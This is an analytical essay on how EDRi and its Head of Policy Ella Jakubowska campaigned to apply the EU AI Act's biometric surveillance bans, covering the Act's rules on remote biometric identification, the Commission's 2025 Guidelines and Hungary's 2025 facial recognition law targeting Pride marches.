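# Ella Jakubowska and EDRi on putting the AI Act's biometric bans into practice

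## 2024: what the Act left open and Jakubowska's call for national bans

Ella Jakubowska is Head of Policy at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. EDRi (2024) announced her appointment on 27 February 2024. She had previously led its advocacy on facial recognition as Senior Policy Advisor. Through the Reclaim Your Face campaign, EDRi had been asking the EU to outlaw what it calls biometric mass surveillance, meaning the untargeted or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data to watch people, especially in public spaces.

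The campaign's main opportunity was the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 21 May. The Act bans some biometric surveillance by police but lets each member state authorise exceptions or pass stricter limits, so EDRi's argument moved from Brussels to the national capitals.

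### The rules in the Act

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Real-time RBI captures, compares and identifies without a significant delay, as when cameras in a station check passers-by against a watch-list. Post RBI, also called retrospective RBI, is used on footage or images after a significant delay. For example, police might run it on CCTV recordings of last month's demonstration.

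Article 5(1)(h) prohibits real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions that apply only where its use is strictly necessary. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the wording and its recitals in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. Police may use real-time RBI to search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable". Finally, they may use it to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in the Act's Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law. The list has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, sabotage and environmental crime.

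Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual". They must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, and only for the time, place and people strictly necessary. In an urgent case, police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also report each use to the national data protection authority and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may rest solely on the system's output.

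Under Article 5(5), police can use the exceptions only if a national law authorises their use and specifies which objectives and offences it covers. The government must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days of its adoption. A member state may also allow only some of the exceptions, or none, and may introduce "more restrictive laws" on RBI. Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office said in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems* that countries can be stricter than the Act but not more relaxed. Because of treaty opt-outs, the policing rules on RBI do not bind Denmark, and do not bind Ireland where it has stayed out of the EU police and judicial cooperation concerned.

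Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full, sets lighter rules for post RBI. Police using it to search for a suspected or convicted person must ask a judicial or administrative authority for authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, and they need no urgent reason for asking afterwards. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not use post RBI in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a proceeding, a threat of crime or a particular missing person. Here too, member states may set stricter rules.

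Article 5 contains three more biometric bans. It prohibits building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. It prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits using biometric data to sort individuals by race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. This last ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets or categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

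The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but their enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The post RBI rules were due to start that same day, the general date in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, delayed them. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones the section containing Article 26 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include RBI. For systems already on the market by then and meant for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030. Under a recital, this grace period applies to the type and model, not the individual unit, so a police force could apparently buy an existing model in 2028 and still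 have until 2030 to comply. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 5(1)(h) and 26(10).

### Jakubowska's model bans

EDRi published *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* on 27 May 2024, six days after the Council's vote. Jakubowska wrote it for campaign groups and activists, drawing on the network's working groups and outside academics. She was disappointed in the Act and warned that it could become a blueprint for the surveillance it was meant to stop, since no EU country had until then explicitly allowed live public facial recognition. EDRi objects to the exceptions however well they are drafted, because a system that looks for one person in a street scans everybody in it, which EDRi holds can never be strictly necessary and proportionate. Jakubowska also cites police pilots in London in which the technology was accurate only about 19% of the time. This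 argument is weaker in the long run because more accurate software would remove the objection.

Jakubowska's preferred national law is a single sentence prohibiting "the use of remote biometric identification systems". The ban would apply regardless of who uses them, where, or how soon after the recording, so it would cover the police, a city council and a supermarket. She thought banning real-time use would be the most straightforward part, given what the Act already provides, and warned that campaigners might have to adapt the wording to each country's police and criminal law.

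An itemised ban separately names real-time RBI by or on behalf of law enforcement agencies, by public authorities and by private actors, as well as retrospective ("post") uses. Campaigners can adapt the list to what a parliament will accept, but that also makes it easy to shorten in committee.

The narrowest version of a national ban repeats the Act's own ban on real-time RBI by police in public spaces. Jakubowska recommends it only as a back-up. She points out that lawmakers might call it redundant, whereas a ban that goes further than the Act gives them a reason to legislate.

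Campaigners could also block any authorising law without seeking a national ban, because the EU ban applies in full unless such a law passes. Jakubowska considers this simpler, and safer in countries with little support for a ban, because there is no bill for opponents to weaken. However, it works only while the political mood lasts. Where support is clear, she prefers a legal ban because it is more durable. That advantage is probably modest, since a later majority can repeal an ordinary statute, and a government with the votes for an authorising law will usually have the votes for a repeal too. A ban would force the government to repeal it openly, which may be of some value.

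Anyone tabling her wording today would first have to correct its legal references. Jakubowska worked from the text before it was published in the Official Journal and cited "EU law 2021/0106", the procedure number of the Commission's proposal. The law is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A full ban would cite its Article 5(5) for real-time RBI and the last sentence of Article 26(10) for post RBI. Recital 37, which she singles out, has kept its number, but it covers only real-time use and, as a recital, explains the rules without conferring a power. For post RBI, a drafter could add the recital reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95*, which says use should be proportionate, strictly necessary and targeted. Her data protection references are still correct. They are Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for users other than police, and Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive,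 the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice authorities. The narrow version needs to cite only Article 5(5) of the Act and Article 10 of the Directive.

Jakubowska expected Germany and Austria to be the most receptive, since their representatives had been the most vocal about real-time RBI during the negotiations. In Germany, a parliamentary hearing had already explored a full ban. Austria's government had presented a statement before the member states' final agreement, and EDRi's guide quotes its complaint that the exceptions "are too far-reaching" and do not match the Austrian understanding of proportionate interference with citizens' rights. Jakubowska argues that the statement rests on EU law, not Austrian law, so campaigners can use it against both real-time and post RBI. This seems to stretch the statement, since the sentence she quotes is about the exceptions to the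 real-time ban and explicitly appeals to an Austrian standard. A government's negotiating statement also does not oblige even that government to pass a ban.

### The fallback

If a government does decide to legislate, Jakubowska wants the authorising law to be as narrow as possible. It could allow one or two of the exceptions instead of all three. It could also drop the "genuine and foreseeable" terrorist threat, which she thinks invites speculative use, and remove offences where catching the culprit is less urgent, such as sabotage, drug trafficking or environmental crime. The law could raise the sentence threshold from four years to six, remove the urgency rules, and allow only an independent judicial authority to approve a use.

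Article 5(5) permits all of these restrictions, but Jakubowska describes the existing rules inaccurately in places. She refers to crimes with a minimum sentence of four years, whereas the Act requires a maximum sentence of at least four years. An offence therefore qualifies if a court could impose four years, even if most offenders get a few months. A six-year threshold drafted in the Act's terms would exclude fewer offences than her phrasing suggests.

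She also writes, incorrectly, that police may waive the prior impact assessment in urgent cases. The assessment must always come first; Article 5(2) lets police postpone only the registration, and Article 5(3) lets them postpone the authorisation by up to 24 hours. Campaigners who repeat her claim would concede an exemption that the Act does not give police.

Her worry that a police body could grant the authorisation in some countries applies more to post RBI than to real-time RBI. For real-time use, the Act requires the administrative authority to be independent. Article 26(10), which covers post RBI, omits the word "independent" and instead requires that the decision be subject to judicial review.

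Jakubowska notes that no EU data protection authority had expressly allowed police to use real-time RBI, and that they generally considered it already illegal under the Law Enforcement Directive. As a last resort, campaigners might therefore persuade a court that it remains illegal even after a government authorises it. Recital 38 of the Act is an obstacle to this argument because it describes the Act's rules on real-time RBI as *lex specialis*, meaning the more specific law that takes precedence, in relation to Article 10 of the directive. Jakubowska also proposes a challenge based on fundamental rights, which avoids this obstacle.

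Part of the guide's analysis comes from Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law who wrote a working note on the exceptions in 2024. He worries that "law enforcement" in the Act could extend to private bodies with a legal duty to help fight crime, such as banks checking for money laundering. The term does have some limits. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that the EU's Court of Justice has kept tax authorities and road safety directorates out of the matching definition in the Law Enforcement Directive. A broad definition also widens the ban along with the exceptions. Korff also worries that authorities might use the Act's regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for trying out AI, to test real-time RBI on the public without an impact assessment or registration. Jakubowska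 treats this as a question for further research.

### Three readings against the text

Jakubowska's most ambitious interpretation is that police may not lawfully use real-time RBI to search for unknown people. The Act allows them to use it only to "confirm the identity" of a targeted person, and she argues that one can confirm only what one already knows. Korff reaches the same conclusion from the Court of Justice's case law on airline passenger records.

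Jakubowska's argument is sound against what she calls "fishing expeditions". Police cannot scan a crowd to learn who is in it, and recital 34 adds that the reference database must suit each particular case. But police might have a clear picture of an armed robber's face and no name, put the picture on a watch-list and scan a railway station. The robber is then a specific target even though nobody knows who he is, and the exception for suspects expressly covers "localisation or identification". If police had to know his identity beforehand, the word "identification" would be almost redundant, and courts are reluctant to read a law that way. Her suggestion that use in a public space can never be "targeted", for which she cites the Italian data protection authority, has the same problem. The exception for victims would have no effect, because it allows a "targeted search" in exactly such spaces.

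Threats are harder still, because police trying to prevent an attack may not have a particular person in mind. Giannini and Tas, in Verfassungsblog, expect this vagueness to let police scan for people who are not formally suspects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, summarising the Act and the Commission's later non-binding Guidelines, lists terrorist threats as an exception to the single-target rule, but Article 5(2) contains no such exception.

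The guide is inconsistent about private companies. In her summary, Jakubowska writes that the Act considers RBI by anyone other than police to be already prohibited. She later writes that the Act does not ban real-time use by actors other than police, and relies on recital 39 to show that the GDPR does. The two statements can just about be reconciled if the prohibition comes from the GDPR and the Act merely acknowledges it. But recital 39 reports only past cases, in which national data protection authorities issued "prohibition decisions" on such uses. The preceding sentence, which she does not quote, describes the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data as "subject to limited exceptions". Nothing in the recital supports her conclusion that consent or a substantial public interest could never justify RBI in a shop or a casino.

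Her claims about how regulators behave are better supported. The Future of Privacy Forum describes large fines in cases connected to Clearview AI, a company that built a facial recognition database from scraped images, and reports that the Dutch authority rejected other parties' interest in fighting crime as a lawful basis. A company that installs RBI today runs a serious legal risk, but a campaigner would have to show case by case that the use breaks the GDPR. The Act's own ban does cover companies working on behalf of the police.

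Jakubowska's claim about post RBI is the least secure. She writes that member states can use it only once they have updated their national laws to meet the Act's conditions, and that it is "de-facto banned" until then. Article 26(10) contains no such requirement. It places its duties directly on the police force or other body using the system. Article 5(5) does require a national law, so the difference looks deliberate. A state may still have to decide which authority handles the requests, but that would not amount to a ban. The Act's conditions also cannot prohibit anything until they apply. The Omnibus has delayed that to December 2027, and to August 2030 for many existing systems.

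The Law Enforcement Directive, which Article 26(10) leaves in force, offers a better argument for a similar result. Police need a basis in law to process biometric data. Giannini and Tas explain in Verfassungsblog that by late 2024 many member states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had only copied the directive's Article 10 into national law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a mere copy too vague to serve as that basis. Giannini and Tas are discussing real-time RBI, but the reasoning should also apply to post RBI. Police in those countries may well lack the legal basis to run facial recognition on stored footage, whatever the AI Act's timetable. The argument does not help campaigners in countries where police law is specific enough.

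Jakubowska had planned to cover post RBI in detail in Part 3 of EDRi's guide, marked "Coming July/August 2024". A copy of the page saved on 22 August 2026 still had that line and nothing under it. Campaigners who wanted to use her full ban therefore had a draft that covered post RBI, but only a few lines in the guide's summary to defend that part of the ban.

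## The Commission's guidelines: what EDRi asked for and what it got

The AI Act bans real-time RBI that works without a "significant delay" and without people's "active involvement", but does not specify how long a delay must be to count as significant or what counts as involvement. It leaves the Commission to issue guidelines on such points. From 13 November to 11 December 2024, the Commission held a public consultation on the prohibitions and the definition of an AI system.

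EDRi made its requests jointly with others in January 2025, when it signed *Human rights and justice must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines*, by the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition. (The file name on EDRi's website has the wrong date, January 2024.) Twenty-three organisations signed, including Amnesty International, Access Now and Statewatch, along with four academics, including Douwe Korff. Jakubowska is not a named signatory.

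The signatories also complained about the consultation. The Commission had given little notice or time to respond, offered no accessible formats, and set strict character limits on complicated and sometimes leading questions. In one question, the Commission asked which systems the definition of AI should exclude, so respondents could argue only for narrowing it. The Commission had also not published draft guidelines, so respondents had to comment on what the consultation text revealed.

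### The requests and the result

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* ("the Guidelines") on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply. The table compares the coalitions' biometric requests with the final text, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Request | Guidelines | Outcome |
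|---|---|---|
| Include real-time RBI developed for export in the ban | The ban covers only use (11, 291) | Refused |
| Posters or flyers do not make passers-by "actively involved" | Knowing about the cameras is not enough; people must step consciously in front of one (306) | Accepted |
| A delay is significant only after at least 24 hours | Case by case, but significant at least once the person has probably left (310) | Refused |
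| Delete the definition of a facial image database | A broad definition (226), with doubts about reverse image search (233) | Partly accepted |
| Allow scraping only of faces linked to a crime | Scraping must target particular people or a pre-defined group, with no link to a crime required (228–231) | Partly accepted |
| Keep "aggression detection" out of the medical and safety exception | A narrower exception (256–260), but many such systems are outside the ban anyway (268, 270) | Partly accepted |
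| Extend the categorisation ban to ethnicity and gender identity | Only the characteristics listed in the Act (283) | Refused |
| Limit the exception for labelling data to law enforcement | The exception also covers other uses (275, 284–286) | Refused |

The guidelines treat cameras on the ceiling of a metro station as remote even if a poster announces them, which is a clear gain for the coalitions. A biometric ticket gate that passengers deliberately approach is not remote. However, one of the Commission's examples weakens the rule. Visitors to a nuclear plant present themselves to an obvious camera, and if the system refuses them entry, it checks their faces against a terrorist watch-list. The Commission considers this not remote because the visitors took part. But they took part in an access check, and recital 15 exempts systems whose "sole purpose" is to confirm identity for access and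 similar uses. Searching a watch-list goes beyond that purpose. Police could use the Commission's reasoning to argue that watch-list checks at stadium turnstiles are not remote either.

The Commission had little choice on exports because the ban on real-time RBI covers only use, while every other ban in Article 5 also covers placing a system on the market. Real-time RBI systems sold in the EU must still meet the Act's rules for high-risk AI, but those rules probably don't apply to systems built only for customers abroad, which never reach the EU market.

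The coalitions feared that a definition of a facial image database would exempt Clearview AI and PimEyes, a search engine for faces, because both claim to store only web addresses or biographical information. The Commission kept a definition but made it broad. It covers any collection of data organised for rapid search that can be used for facial recognition, even if it is temporary or decentralised. In one of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles Clearview, a company scrapes social media, converts the faces into mathematical representations and stores them with their web addresses.

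PimEyes has more room to argue that the ban does not cover it. Under paragraph 233, a system that takes one person's picture and searches the internet for matches is doing targeted scraping, and the Commission doubts that the matches form a database. This reasoning fits a tool that starts searching only when someone uploads a photo, but not one that has already collected and indexed millions of faces, so whether the ban applies should depend on how the search engine works. The ban also does not cover databases completed before February 2025 unless someone expands them by untargeted scraping, though data protection law still applies to them.

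On emotion recognition, the coalitions wanted to distinguish genuine medical equipment, such as heart monitors, from anything that infers emotions, and to exclude anything that infers emotions from the exception to the ban. Taken literally, this would have left the exception with nothing to cover, because a heart monitor that does not infer emotions is not banned in the first place.

The Commission instead limited therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and safety to the protection of life and health, excluding property. An employer cannot use the exception to look for burnout. A school could still try to use it for software that detects pupils about to turn violent, by claiming to protect life and health. The exception hardly matters in stadiums and stations, because the ban covers only workplaces and education. The Commission even exempts from the ban systems that incidentally read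 security guards' emotions while looking for aggression in a crowd, provided that the operator puts safeguards in place.

The coalitions wanted the categorisation ban extended because, they argued, ethnicity can reveal race, and gender identity can reveal sex life or sexual orientation. In the Commission's examples, however, the ban covers a system that claims to deduce race from a voice, but not one that sorts people by skin colour, although few characteristics are closer to race. A court might still treat ethnicity as part of race. *Prohibited practices*, an English overview from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, uses "ethnicity" where the Act has "race", but that may just be a translator's choice.

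The coalitions' argument about labelling was weaker. They thought the Act clearly allows biometric data to be labelled and filtered only in law enforcement. But Article 5(1)(g) mentions labelling or filtering first, then categorising "in the area of law enforcement", and those last words may qualify only the categorising. Recital 30 gives law enforcement only as an example. The Commission's reading also lets developers label data by ethnic group to check whether a recruitment system discriminates.

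### A protester's photo after 20 minutes and after six hours

Of the Commission's refusals, the one on delay has the largest consequences for protesters. Under paragraph 310, a delay generally counts as significant at least once the person "is likely to have left the place" where the system captured their data. The Commission notes that the same devices increasingly perform both real-time and post remote biometric identification, so the difference between the two is timing. EDRi and its partners later relied on paragraph 310 against Hungary.

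Suppose a police camera photographs a woman at 3 p.m. in a city square, at a rally that will last until 5 p.m. Police suspect her of organising it without notifying the authorities, a minor offence that fits none of the Act's exceptions. At 3.20 p.m. they run her photo through a facial recognition database. She is probably still in the square, so this is real-time RBI and the Act bans it. If they wait until 9 p.m., she has probably gone home, so the search is post RBI, which the Act permits under conditions that do not yet apply. Both searches fall within the 24 hours set by the coalitions' test, under which the Act would ban both.

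The result after 20 minutes is not certain, because the Commission's sentence identifies some delays as significant without ruling out that a shorter one could be too. The police could therefore argue that a 20-minute delay is significant even though she is still there. Paragraph 311 weakens that argument, because it describes real-time systems as a means of reacting quickly at a given place, and a search at 3.20 would let officers find her in the crowd.

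A march would be harder to judge. The woman might pass the camera in a minute and be several streets away 20 minutes later, still among the demonstrators. She would have left "the place" if that means the street corner, but not if it means the whole demonstration, and the Commission does not settle this. On the narrower reading, the ban would stop applying within minutes wherever people keep moving, as in a metro corridor. The Act counts a "limited short delay" as real time, to prevent circumvention. This should cover police who deliberately hold back footage for a few minutes, but the Act does not say how long such a delay can be.

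A 24-hour minimum would have been far easier to apply, since a protester would need only the times of the photo and the search. But it is hard to derive from the words "without a significant delay", which seem to mean much less than a day. The Commission's test might also protect people for longer at a week-long protest camp, where a search after 30 hours would have met the coalitions' minimum even though the person would probably still be there.

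In a similar case that the Commission discusses, police take CCTV footage of someone who organised a protest without notice, an offence carrying up to six months in prison, and compare it with photos from social media. The Commission concludes that the AI Act does not prohibit this retrospective search. But it says in a footnote that it is "questionable" whether the search would be strictly necessary, as the Law Enforcement Directive requires. It cites *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found facial recognition disproportionate against a demonstrator who posed no risk to public order or transport safety. So the woman in the square would have a case against the 9 p.m. search under data protection and human rights law, not under the Act's ban.

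### Jakubowska's readings in the light of the Guidelines

The Commission supports the objection to fishing expeditions in Jakubowska's 2024 guide. In one of its examples, police park a camera van outside a football stadium and use a watch-list that mixes suspects in serious crimes with burglars, people of interest to the intelligence services and vulnerable people. The police could lawfully look for some of these people, but the Commission considers the list too unspecific and this use prohibited.

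The guidelines give less support to her claim that police may never use real-time RBI to search for unknown people. In another example, police investigating burglaries have only a composite picture based on eyewitness accounts, and they select custody photos of people who resemble it. The Commission describes this as a search for "a targeted suspect", although nobody knows who he is. The search is unlawful because burglary is not among the offences in Annex II. If he were wanted for murder, the search would apparently not be ruled out just because he is unidentified.

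The Commission also treats RBI by private companies and post RBI by police as outside the Article 5 ban, contrary to the broader claims in Jakubowska's guide. In the Commission's example, a shopping mall that uses RBI to look for shoplifters breaks the ban only if it acts for the police. The Commission also cites decisions against a Dutch supermarket and football clubs in France and Spain, which support her view that regulators are strict.

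The Commission gives a similar answer to Korff's worry about banks. Under this ban, a bank is engaged in law enforcement if it acts on police instructions, but not if it looks for money laundering on its own behalf. Korff's question about regulatory sandboxes remains open. The Commission says a city that tests facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival must follow the Act's RBI rules unless it uses a sandbox or the Act's separate scheme for real-world testing.

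### EDRi's assessment

EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is much more positive than the table above. According to the report, the Commission incorporated the recommendations "to a large extent", thanks to years of work by a group of 20 active EDRi members and some allies. The passage is unsigned, so this is the organisation's assessment and not a statement by Jakubowska.

EDRi's assessment is too generous for the biometric requests, since the Commission accepted one of the eight in full and three in part. EDRi was judging the whole document, which also covers social scoring and predictive policing, and its recommendations may have gone well beyond the joint statement. Even so, the Commission refused the requests that would have widened the ban on real-time RBI most. EDRi's influence is also hard to measure, because without a published draft readers cannot tell whether the Commission changed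 paragraph 306 in response to the coalitions or had planned it all along.

EDRi cites one specific success, saying that the Guidelines resolved its criticism of "the blanket exception for national security uses". The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and EDRi is concerned that governments could invoke this exclusion to avoid the bans. The joint statement had made no request about it.

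The Commission's guidelines clarify the limits of the AI Act's national security exclusion, largely by restating recital 24 and existing case law. Under paragraphs 22 to 28, the exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not on who uses it. Police who borrow an intelligence agency's system for law enforcement, even temporarily, must comply with the Act. Preventing threats to public security counts as law enforcement, and the Act also covers EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex. But paragraph 26 confirms that an intelligence agency, or a company working for one, may use real-time remote biometric identification for national security without complying with the Act. The guidelines do not fully resolve the problem, because the Commission could not remove an exclusion that Parliament and the Council wrote into Article 2.

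The same annual report acknowledges that gaps remain and calls for a full ban on biometric mass surveillance. One gap is that the Act bans certain uses of cameras capable of live facial recognition, but not their installation. In another of the Commission's examples, police install such cameras near places of worship and places popular with LGBT+ people.

### What non-binding means

The Commission approved the text of the guidelines in February 2025 but, as heise online's *AI Act in practice* explains, delayed formal adoption until translations were ready. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) therefore dates them to July. Adoption did not make them binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) reserves authoritative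 interpretation for the EU's Court of Justice.

A police force's legal duty comes from Article 5 alone. Ignoring paragraph 310 is not an offence in itself, and a force that follows it by waiting six hours, because the Commission's test seems to allow it, could still lose in court if a judge reads "significant delay" more strictly. Most forces will probably treat the Guidelines as the safest reading available, and regulators are likely to start from them too. The Bundesnetzagentur bases its overview of the prohibitions on them, and the law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, takes them as a sign of how the Commission will coordinate enforcement.

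A national court may find the Guidelines persuasive or depart from them, and it can ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act. The Commission describes its examples as indicative, because each case needs its own assessment. The prohibitions, by contrast, have direct effect. According to paragraph 432, people affected can enforce them in national courts and request interim injunctions without waiting for a regulator to act. The woman photographed at the rally could therefore sue over the 3.20 search under Article 5 and cite paragraph 310. The police could cite the same paragraph to defend the 9 p.m. search.

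The Commission can also amend or withdraw the Guidelines in light of experience or court rulings, and it invites civil society to contribute to future consultations. The coalitions could use a consultation to ask again for 24 hours, or at least for a definition of "the place". A ban on exports or an end to the national security exclusion would instead require a change to the Act.

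## 2025: Hungary's facial recognition law as the first test

Six weeks after the AI Act's prohibitions began to apply, Hungary passed a law that EDRi considers a breach of them. On 18 March 2025, its Parliament amended three statutes within 24 hours and without public debate. The amendments, which took effect on 15 April, banned Pride marches and similar events and allowed facial recognition for all infractions, a category of minor offences that includes jaywalking.

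The amended Assembly Act prohibits gatherings that breach, among other rules, a ban on "depicting or promoting homosexuality" to minors, which Parliament added to child protection law in 2021. Anyone who takes part in a prohibited gathering commits an infraction. The fine is 200,000 forints (about €500), according to Zsiros's Euronews article *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*. Organising such a gathering is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. Under the amended Infraction Act, courts and authorities may use facial recognition whenever they do not know who the offender is. Previously they could do so only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence.

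### From a photo to a name

The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the facial recognition system. The system's register consists of biometric templates, which are mathematical representations of faces. The Institute makes them from pictures on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from criminal and asylum records, so the register covers ordinary citizens as well as people with a police record. The Institute deletes its copies of the pictures and keeps each template with a connection code that links it to the original in a government database.

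EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis written with three partner organisations, describes two ways of searching this register. In one, an expert comparison, the police send the Institute a picture and a request. The Institute's experts convert the picture into a template, check it against the register and, if necessary, fetch the original photos of possible matches. A result counts as a match only if two experts reach it independently. The Institute then sends the police the connection code, which they use to obtain the person's picture from the government database.

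Automatic comparison is available for infractions and police identity checks. Officers connect directly to the Institute's system and submit a still image. The software converts it into a template and returns the connection codes of the five closest matches. The police decide which of the five may be the suspect and request those pictures. No expert has to confirm the result. Because the software only ranks likenesses, all five could be the wrong person.

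### The case against the law

EDRi's partners on the analysis were the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL published it as *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* on 28 April 2025, and EDRi followed on 6 May. Only the four organisations are listed as authors, so Jakubowska's contribution is unclear.

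Their main argument is that automatic comparison counts as real-time RBI, although it works on still images. Under the Act, the delay matters rather than the format, and recital 17 extends the ban to "near-live" material. An officer at a demonstration could submit a frame from police video and receive five candidates while the marcher is still in the street. The outcome for the marcher would be the same as with a live camera. This part of the argument is convincing, because live systems also compare individual frames, so the use of stills does not determine whether a system is real-time. The Commission's test, in paragraph 310 of the Guidelines, depends on whether the person has probably left.

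The organisations also argue that the law itself breaches the ban. It does not require the police to wait until a demonstration is over, so it does not rule out real-time use, whatever equipment the Institute has now. They add that the prospect of being identified deters people from protesting, which recital 32 gives as one of the reasons for the ban.

The ban covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences, so Hungary could reply that infractions fall outside it. The organisations point out that the Court of Justice considers the nature of the offence and of the penalty as well as the national label, and that these fines are meant to punish. The European Court of Human Rights has treated minor offences connected with public assemblies as criminal. The organisations also argue that it would be absurd for people suspected of lesser offences to have weaker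 protection than people suspected of serious ones.

They overstate one point when they write that Hungary's data protection statute considers infraction proceedings to be criminal proceedings. The definition they quote lists the two separately and counts both as law enforcement. The definition still helps their argument, because it would be awkward for Hungary to deny to the EU that infraction proceedings are law enforcement when they count as such under its own statute.

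Their best point is that organising a banned march is a crime even under Hungarian law, and a camera used to find organisers captures everyone around them. If the ban did not extend to infractions, the police could use the same system to search for organisers and ordinary marchers, but only the search for organisers would be subject to the Act.

The organisations argue that the Act's exceptions do not apply. Taking part in a march is not among the offences in Annex II, and even organising one carries a maximum sentence of one year in prison, while the Act requires a maximum of at least four. The organisations also found no technical or procedural safeguards in the Hungarian law, so it could not authorise the use of facial recognition even to find a murder suspect.

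### Hungary's best defence

Hungary could answer that its police search recorded images, which is post RBI and therefore not banned. Recital 17 describes post RBI as involving pictures or footage "generated before the use of the system", and the police must have a picture before they can submit it. But the ban would cover almost nothing if this wording were taken literally, since even a live camera records a face before the software compares it.

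The defence is much stronger when it relies on timing. If the police film a march on Saturday and search the footage on Tuesday, the marchers have already left and the search is post RBI, as in the Commission's example of the protest organiser.

The Act also bans the use of a real-time system, not the ability to use one. Hungary could argue that its own law does not specify when police may run a search, so they must wait as the AI Act, which applies to them directly, requires. There would then be no breach until an officer ran a search too soon. The Commission can challenge a law as well as a practice, as it did with the 2021 amendments, but it would have to persuade the Court of Justice that a power with both lawful and unlawful uses breaches a ban on use.

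That argument has some merit, because a law that gives officers a direct connection and doesn't require them to wait makes a breach likely. But the organisations go further, concluding that "any use of a system on the basis of the FRT Act" (their name for the facial recognition law) would manifestly break the AI Act's rules. That can't be true of the search on Tuesday.

They also consider the system indisputably remote. This is true of crowd footage, but at an identity check a person may knowingly face an officer's camera, which could count as active involvement under the Guidelines.

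The Tuesday search might still fail the Law Enforcement Directive's strict necessity test, since identifying peaceful marchers to fine them would be hard to justify. The organisations mention the directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights but develop only their AI Act argument. That focus made the case a clear test of the new law, but it also made the case depend on when the police run their searches, the one fact the organisations could not establish.

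### What the organisations had to assume

They acknowledged assuming that the police use automatic comparison in all infraction proceedings and that officers can open such proceedings on the spot. They also assumed that officers at a demonstration can already have a direct connection to the Institute's system, instead of having to request one afterwards. Finally, they assumed that the images come from the police's own video, since the police commonly record assemblies.

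They filed a freedom of information request with the Hungarian police to check these assumptions. They also asked the Commission's AI Office to find out how the police get a connection, how quickly they get it, and what role the Institute's experts play. By late June 2025, freedom of information requests had produced nothing relevant. Zsiros reported that experts doubted the administration had the technical resources to monitor the march.

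### Three letters to the Commission

EDRi acted before these questions were answered. Member states did not have to set up their national regulators for the AI Act until August 2025, after Budapest Pride, so the Commission was the obvious body to approach. It could open an infringement procedure, which lets it take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law.

In April, 24 organisations called on the Commission to put interim measures in place and investigate the use of real-time RBI against protesters (EDRi, *Civil society to European Commission*, 2025). EDRi published the appeal on 17 April, before the legal analysis was out.

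EDRi and 46 other organisations wrote again on 24 June, four days before Budapest Pride, to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three commissioners. They asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure over Article 5 of the AI Act and the right to peaceful assembly. They also asked it to obtain the technical details from Hungary, and to request interim measures from the Court of Justice in the pending case against the 2021 law. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, which signed the letter, has the full text on its website.

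The June letter makes a firmer claim than the analysis behind it. The signatories call Hungary's measures "the first known violation" of the Act's prohibitions, but they knew only of a law that could permit a violation, and they ask the Commission to find out how the police use the technology.

On 30 September, ECNL, Liberties and HCLU sent a third letter, ahead of a Pride march in the southern city of Pécs. EDRi was not a sender, though it later published ECNL's account. According to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), the three groups asked for an infringement procedure, an expedited hearing and interim measures to stop Hungary from using the laws until judgment. It was sensible to ask for speed, because the Court did not rule on the 2021 law until almost five years after Hungary adopted it.

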